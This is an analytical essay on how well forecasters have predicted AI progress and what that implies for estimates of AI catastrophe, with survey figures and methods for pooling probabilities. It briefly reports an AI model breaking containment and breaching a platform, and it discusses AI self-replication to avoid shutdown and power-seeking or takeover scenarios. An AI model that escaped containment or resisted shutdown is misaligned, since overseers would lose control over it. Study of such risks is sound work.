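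The organisers wrote these questions before anyone knew the answers, so nobody picked questions that forecasters were already known to have got wrong. However, the figures leave out the tournament's other measures of AI progress.

### Contests before the tournament

Two earlier exercises gave similar results. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores and compared them with outcomes between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the true scores on tests such as MATH were so high that forecasters had considered them very unlikely. Paid superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who knows machine learning well, were the best calibrated.

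Metaculus also ran a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that the tournament's forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts make forecasts every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

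Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including some Todd made as a panellist. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Todd predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

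The comparison with the later score is not exact. Epoch AI, which runs the test, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If many of the old answers were wrong, no system could have scored 94% on the version forecasters had in mind. However, the 40% score came before the update and was already higher than Todd and most of the panel expected the score to be a year later.

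The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best AI system reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, which is seven points above what AI had reached roughly four years earlier.

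METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something closer to practical work. Its 80% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and the other two groups' medians allowed for little more progress in the remaining seven months.

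The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December 2026 means the horizon would double about every seven months. Todd predicted 6 hours, which means doubling about every four months, and judged in October that this was on track. The experts also expected 8-hour tasks in 2030, which implies that after 2026 the horizon would take about three years to double. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but the panel as a whole evidently expected a sharp slowdown that had not begun. Superforecasters expected 8-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts, so experts do not always expect faster AI progress than superforecasters do.

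Even people who expected fast progress sometimes underestimated it. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. In 2026, the group wrote that coding agents had improved faster over the previous few months than it had expected, but it estimated that events overall had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

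### A famous open problem

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems that mathematicians considered important.

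Survey respondents gave dates, but we can estimate the probability their answers implied. If the chance of a solution were the same every year and the total chance reached 50% in 2054, the chance of a solution by September 2026 would be about 4%. A researcher who expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved would have given a lower probability for 2026.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human forecasters and the AI systems that now match them gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, within months. Todd had earlier estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

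A figure near 5% was easy to derive from the past rate, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years before 2026, or 4% a year. But that rate described human mathematicians, and the question was whether AI had become good enough to solve one. Todd had suspected that having a new idea was much harder than answering hard questions with known solutions, like those in FrontierMath. That was a reasonable guess, though extrapolating from test scores could not have shown whether it was right.

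The wording of such questions also matters. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems. Someone who expected mathematicians to work with AI, but did not expect AI to find a proof alone, could reasonably give a much higher probability here than on the question about AI solving a problem itself.

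Neither the 5% forecast nor the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad proves much alone, because some events that well-calibrated forecasters consider unlikely do happen. To know whether AI events given small probabilities happen too often, we need to know how many other AI events forecasters put under 5% and how many of those did not happen, and nobody has published that count.

### Which forecasts to count

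Critics of forecasters usually start from a surprise and look up who failed to predict it, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The same habit makes bold forecasters look better than they should, because a search for people who foresaw a breakthrough will always find someone. For example, Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy" in 2025.

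A different list gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The other four were too optimistic:

- that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
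- that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The ledger selects for claims that drew attention, so most of its entries come from people who promised too much. Todd rated AI company leaders' forecasts more favorably, finding that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

A fairer test scores every question in a set written in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for one survey, and the forecasters did much better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although the score had been only 2% shortly before OpenAI's o3 model appeared and 24% after. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering, and a little too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. It was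 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (a forecast of 60% against a score of 72.6%), and on Cybench, which tests hacking skills (62% against 82%).

Older forecasts of AI had a mixed record too. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays, and judged their estimates about right overall. He wrote before the advances in mathematics, and his verdict depends on how strictly one reads the milestones, some of which are clearer than others. Still, it counts against the idea that experts have always underestimated the speed of AI progress.

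Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate than forecasts of test scores in some ways and less accurate in others. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one. Most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That error was much smaller than the errors in forecasts of mathematics and programming scores.

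Political forecasts tended to predict too much change. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text generators would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. But he also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, neither of which happened as described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* have also been roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and the main Chinese developers still compete with one another. Nardo attributes the difference to the fact that progress in capabilities, unlike politics, often follows a steady line on a logarithmic graph.

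### Hydrogen, carbon capture and simple rules

Forecasters in the XPT underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, with medians of $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) in 2024. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

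Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI, which probably explains part of why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. An educated sample of the public was much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

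Expecting little change is a good habit in most forecasting. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that assuming things will change more slowly than you think is a good rule of thumb for short-term questions but may mislead on longer ones. For example, a government that has lasted ten years will probably last another three months. But when a quantity keeps doubling, assuming little change becomes less accurate the further ahead one looks.

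Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule is a poor way to forecast AI, since it would have predicted no improvement on MATH or MMLU. The trend rule is a more useful comparison, and people with detailed knowledge and good judgement could not improve on it using the same information. Their accuracy on these questions also had no clear link with how dangerous they thought AI was.

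### Small probabilities or speed

These results could have arisen because forecasters assign too little probability to unlikely outcomes in general, or because they misjudged how fast AI was improving. The second error would make some small probabilities far too low and others too high. METR's time horizon shows how to tell the two errors apart.

Suppose a forecaster in April 2026 expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours by 1.2 doublings before the end of the year, with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. The first column of percentages shows the probabilities this implies. The second shows the true chances if the expected growth should have been two doublings, with the same standard deviation. The third shows them if the expected growth was right but the standard deviation should have been 0.8 doublings.

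| Longest task at the end of the year | Stated chance | True chance if growth is faster | True chance if the range is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 2.3% | 0.003% | 16% |
| At least 3.4 hours | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| At least 6 hours | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |

Forecasters can underestimate the speed of AI progress or give too narrow a range of outcomes. With either error, fast progress that was given a 2.3% chance happens far more often than that. Underestimating speed also makes mid-range forecasts inaccurate and the small probability given to slow progress much too high. Too narrow a range leaves mid-range forecasts accurate but produces surprises in both directions.

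Forecasters' errors on AI seem to come more from underestimating the speed of progress. Superforecasters gave 20.1% to the QuALITY result and 9.3% to the MATH result, so their mid-range and low forecasts missed as well as the 2.3% one. Nearly all the large errors on test scores were underestimates of progress. On the other XPT subjects, many events that forecasters considered unlikely did not happen, so there is no sign that they generally put small probabilities too low. The Millennium Prize forecast fits this explanation less well, because it depended on whether an ability to answer test questions would carry over to open problems.

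Todd describes how such an error can arise. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older, slower rate. Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the two, but the faster trend held. Todd had also treated scores as rising by equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% is better understood as equal to a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal steps will predict 12% after a score of 10% and be badly wrong within a year. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that the later forecasts were more accurate.

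Assuming a speed halfway between two possible trends also gives extreme outcomes too little probability. In the example above, a forecaster who thinks the slow and fast trends are equally likely should average the two chances of reaching 6 hours, 2.3% and 50%, to get 26%. A forecaster who assumes the halfway speed, with the same spread, gets 16%. Most of the error comes from picking the wrong speed, but treating an uncertain speed as known adds to it.

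It is less certain that forecasters have a lasting bias about AI. Benchmark scores rise together, so dozens of missed forecasts may reflect only a few independent mistakes. Four main rounds of forecasts have underestimated test scores: the Metaculus tournament, Steinhardt's contests, the XPT and LEAP. If each round were equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would err in the same direction one time in eight. The rounds also overlap in time, so even that figure overstates the evidence for a bias. The survey about 2025 did not continue the pattern, as its median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact.

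Alexander, who talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there. Alexander says top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, but that some experts don't think there is a problem. Their view is reasonable if the misses are a few related errors, since good forecasters will sometimes misjudge an unusually fast period. Their case weakened in the summer of 2026, when forecasters who had seen several years of surprises still gave a 5% chance to a result that OpenAI announced within months.

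Superforecasters and experts have begun to raise their estimates of AI's impact. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters' increase was about twice the experts', as would be expected if they had realized they had been underestimating AI progress.

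A more direct test of small probabilities will come when the next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

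## What the AI record says about estimates of AI catastrophe

Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves, so if faster progress makes an AI catastrophe more likely, their estimates of catastrophe may also be too low. Nobody can check those estimates against outcomes, but we can work out how much each one depends on the speed of progress. The dependence varies because researchers have asked different people about different events.

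### The main estimates

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which the deaths would occur within a five-year period. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The following spring, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the study of 22 people that Karger described. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion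 a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the study, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

LEAP's panel answered a version of the XPT's catastrophe question between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians for three dates. In late 2025, a team at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher probabilities, but for a much milder sort of catastrophe.

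| Study | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned experts 20% |
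| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Experts 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Experts at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Some well-known researchers are closer to the concerned group. Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within a decade at more than 10%, which is at least five times what LEAP's median expert gave for a smaller disaster by 2050. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers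 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Such a loss of control would not necessarily kill anyone.

### One million deaths or $100 billion

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at one million deaths, far below a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people. This level also includes financial losses above $100 billion. MIT FutureTech's published version of the scale adds political outcomes such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

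A risk can pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's median expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. If losses rise steadily in the years between, the total for 2026 to 2030 is about $170 billion, though AI would cause only part of it. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

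The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Both assume no new safeguards against AI risks. With cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%. These figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the other studies report medians.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one in five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The experts' answers also covered financial and political disasters, though most people would read the figure as the chance of millions of deaths. The team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the full definition.

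It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks into one probability. If each had an independent 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one happening. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked for a combined probability, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both of the top two headings.

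LEAP's panel considered an event closer in size to those in the Delphi study, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that the event, if it happens, will have happened by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. So superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about AI harm on this scale, and the two groups disagree only about much larger disasters. The Delphi panel still looks more pessimistic than either group, since LEAP's event covers every kind of AI harm and needs only 50 deaths.

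### What faster progress adds

LEAP's experts also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The first two columns of percentages below are the experts' medians. The last two are hypothetical, and show the overall risk for someone who accepts those medians and assigns a 20% or 60% chance to rapid progress and the rest to slow progress.

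| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Total with a 20% chance of rapid progress | Total with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.26% | 0.63% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6.8% |

For 2100, the first total is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and the second is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. Tripling the chance of rapid progress less than doubles the total, because some of the risk remains even if progress is slow. Someone certain of rapid progress would still estimate only 10%. The total for 2030 more than doubles but stays below 1%.

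The experts' overall medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% lie about a quarter of the way from the slow figure to the rapid one for 2030 and 2050, and more than a third of the way for 2100. That suggests they gave rapid progress roughly a one-in-four chance, though medians from separate questions don't have to fit together. In an earlier LEAP survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched the world best. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains, this is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, but so would one who was sure that the evidence would be mixed and that 23% of the panel would choose it. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the difference.

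The gap between 2% and 10% doesn't measure how much danger speeding up AI would add. Alexander uses an election to explain the problem. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so a forecast of a bad economy if the opposition wins doesn't mean that its policies would cause one. Similarly, AI progress may be rapid because countries are racing one another, and the race could be dangerous for other reasons. Someone who learns that progress is rapid can reasonably move towards the 10% figure, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down can't assume that doing so would remove the whole difference.

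In one study, forecasters underestimated AI progress on an ability that affected their risk estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median respondent expected models to reach that level after 2030. The researchers then tested existing models and found that they had already reached it.

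Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% to about 14%. The higher figure depended on other abilities besides passing the virology test, so the test result doesn't justify the whole increase. The experts thought model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4%. By their estimates, whether governments and companies take these precautions matters almost as much as what the models can do.

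### Disagreement that speed does not explain

Superforecasters made the largest errors about the speed of AI progress, but correcting those errors would not bring their risk estimates up to the experts'. After the XPT, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts answered a further survey. In the XPT, these superforecasters had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and these experts 2%. When the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, their medians rose to 1% and 6%. This assumption narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold.

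The sceptics and the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people.

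LEAP's experts seem to fall somewhere in between. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, yet they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at only 5%. Most of them must expect people to live alongside such systems for decades without a catastrophe.

The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Forecasters who assumed slow change did badly at predicting AI test scores, which is a reason to doubt the sceptics' assumption. But most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. That success is more relevant to the sceptics' estimate, which depends on how fast AI changes the world rather than how fast AI improves.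 It is still weak support, because those forecasts covered years when AI couldn't do most jobs.

The two groups identified one question that mattered to both, which was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The concerned group would worry less if no such evidence appeared. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The reported breach is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than any test score, although a single break-in is not self-replication.

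The sceptics gave low estimates but still thought the risk mattered. One wrote that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk". When the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the most accurate forecasters in the XPT also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk, which would have been a reason to trust low estimates. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither side can therefore cite its overall record in the tournament as evidence that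 it is right about extinction.

The test may have missed a real link. All participants answered questions about the same 38 outcomes, and adding participants doesn't make up for having so few questions. A single accuracy score also averages the AI questions with those on climate technology, where expecting rapid change was a mistake. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who gave higher estimates of AI risk, were more accurate than the superforecasters. That comparison involves only a few related questions, so it is only slight evidence for the experts' higher risk estimates.

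The tournament's organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, as a substitute for accuracy on questions that nobody can score yet. This method is called reciprocal scoring. The participants who did best at it gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the best fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts.

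Superforecasters' advantage over experts at predicting other people's answers would be good evidence for the low estimates if people with that skill also predict the distant future well, but nobody has shown that they do. Superforecasters had this advantage only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so knowing one another's opinions may have helped them more than insight into AI.

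### Who becomes an AI expert

People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to study that risk, so surveys of experts on AI risk include many people who were worried before they became experts. Of the XPT's experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the same movement recommended the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration.

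The Delphi study had a similar problem. Its organisers traced 826 of their invitations, and 20% of the recipients completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may worry more than AI experts in general. They also acknowledge that participants rated only the risks they specialised in and may take those risks especially seriously.

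Estimates from Samotsvety Forecasting, a group with a forecasting record, give a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Eleven members estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, and their combined answer was 38%. Among the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, it was 23%. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. Even 23% is far above the superforecasters' estimate in the XPT, so good forecasters don't always give low estimates.

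The choice of experts may affect estimates of AI catastrophe more than several years of news about AI. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. In 2026, after AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected, LEAP's experts gave estimates of 2% and 5% on nearly the same question. The most likely explanation is that LEAP's panel, which includes economists and people from industry as well as computer scientists, had fewer members who were already worried. Some experts may also have become less worried, as several members of the concerned group did in 2023.

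Selection doesn't show that the worried experts are wrong. Some of them presumably entered the field because they found the evidence convincing, and knowing the field helps with at least some forecasts. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did. Superforecasters were also selected, based on their accuracy on short-term questions, where expecting little change is usually right.

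### Obstacles, responses and unknown routes

Humanity has survived every technology so far, but for nearly all of that time no machine could make its own plans, so the record is only weak evidence about AI. Participants in the XPT relied more on practical obstacles. Killing all but 5,000 people would mean reaching the two million who live in the Sahara and some 10,000 members of uncontacted tribes, and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. These obstacles are a good reason to think extinction much less likely than a catastrophe. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts 25%. The obstacles matter much less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people live in places that are easy to reach.

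Catastrophe may also require several things to go wrong in succession. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause more than $1 trillion in damage. He multiplied four probabilities, each assuming the previous steps:

- that people could build AI systems capable of this at a reasonable cost (65%)
- that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%)
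- that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that looked attractive (40%)
- that some of the systems in use would cause damage on that scale (65%)

The result is about 14%. If the estimate for every step were 10 points too high, the correct result would be 6%, and if every estimate were 10 points too low, it would be 25%. This sensitivity gives the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration some reason to distrust arguments with many steps, as they did. But the errors can go either way, so distrust of the method isn't a reason to prefer a lower number.

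People may also react in time to prevent a catastrophe. Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill 10% of humanity. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates during the adversarial collaboration did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. But GPT-4 also showed that AI was moving quickly, and LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

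Other considerations suggest that the estimates are too low. A forecaster who adds up the chances of an engineered disease, an AI-run war and a takeover leaves out routes nobody has thought of, and a system more capable than its designers might find one. LEAP's question also covered only catastrophes caused directly by AI. Some participants argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If AI made a nuclear war more likely but did not start it, forecasters might reasonably leave that war out.

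The way the question was asked may instead have raised the estimates. The XPT's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, and participants answered in percentages. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction when they answered in odds, but nobody has repeated that experiment with experts.

### Whether the small probabilities are inverted

Inversion is possible for AI catastrophes, but nobody has shown it. The errors on test scores and mathematics came mostly from misjudging the speed of progress, and by the experts' own figures, that mistake would account for only a limited error in their risk estimates. Replacing LEAP's overall medians with those for rapid progress raises the estimate from 0.3% to 1% by 2030, from 2% to 5% by 2050 and from 5% to 10% by 2100. For the true risk by 2030 to be 3%, ten times the median, the experts would also have to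 be wrong about what rapid progress leads to. This is quite possible, since nobody has observed the effects of rapid progress, but the record of test scores provides no direct evidence of such an error.

Reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe would do little to show whether the experts' estimate is right. The chance of that outcome is 99.7% if they are right and 97% if the risk is ten times their figure, so it would shift the odds between the two by only about 3%.

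LEAP's question about an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage offers a better test. The experts' answers imply a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. If that is three times too low, the chance is 48%. The evidence would favour 48% over 16% by three to one if the event happens by then, and 16% over 48% by 1.6 to one if it doesn't. But the panel thought such an event would most likely come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either would be only indirect evidence about whether people could lose control of AI.

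## Asking for, combining and automating small probabilities

Survey estimates of AI catastrophe combine answers that often differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 25%. There are several reasonable ways to pool these answers, and the highest pooled estimate is 33 times the lowest.

### Four ways to combine five answers

The mean of the five answers is 6.3% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds is 1.5%. It is calculated by turning each answer into odds, multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. Multiplying the averaged log-odds by 1.5 before turning them back into a probability gives 0.19%. The table also shows what happens when one answer changes.

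| Method | All five answers | Without the 25% answer | With one in a million in place of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.3% | 1.65% | 6.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 0.71% | 0.39% |
| Log-odds multiplied by 1.5 | 0.19% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, while the geometric mean is sensitive to the lowest ones. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four people said.

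The best method depends on why people disagree. If only one of the five understands the danger and nobody can tell which one, the mean is the right probability. If all five are judging the same evidence and their errors are random on the log-odds scale, the geometric mean is better. The median is safest when a few people may have misread the question or written 50% to mean "no idea". The choice of method can decide a policy, because a measure worth adopting only above a 5% risk would qualify under the mean but not under the other three methods.

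### Pushing a crowd's forecast towards zero

The fourth method, which forecasters call extremizing, makes sense when each person knows only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then learns a separate fact that lowers their estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds and get 1 to 81, or 1.2%. Averaging the two estimates would still give 10%, which is too high. If both people learned the same fact, 10% is already right, and pushing it lower would count that fact twice.

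Extremizing is also difficult to apply to small probabilities. It moves a forecast away from 50%, but the evidence may have moved people away from some other starting point.

| How both people reached 1% | Correct joint forecast |
|---|---|
| Both started at 10%, and each learned a separate reassuring fact | 0.09% |
| Both relied on the same evidence | 1% |
| Both started at 0.1%, and each learned a separate worrying fact | 9% |

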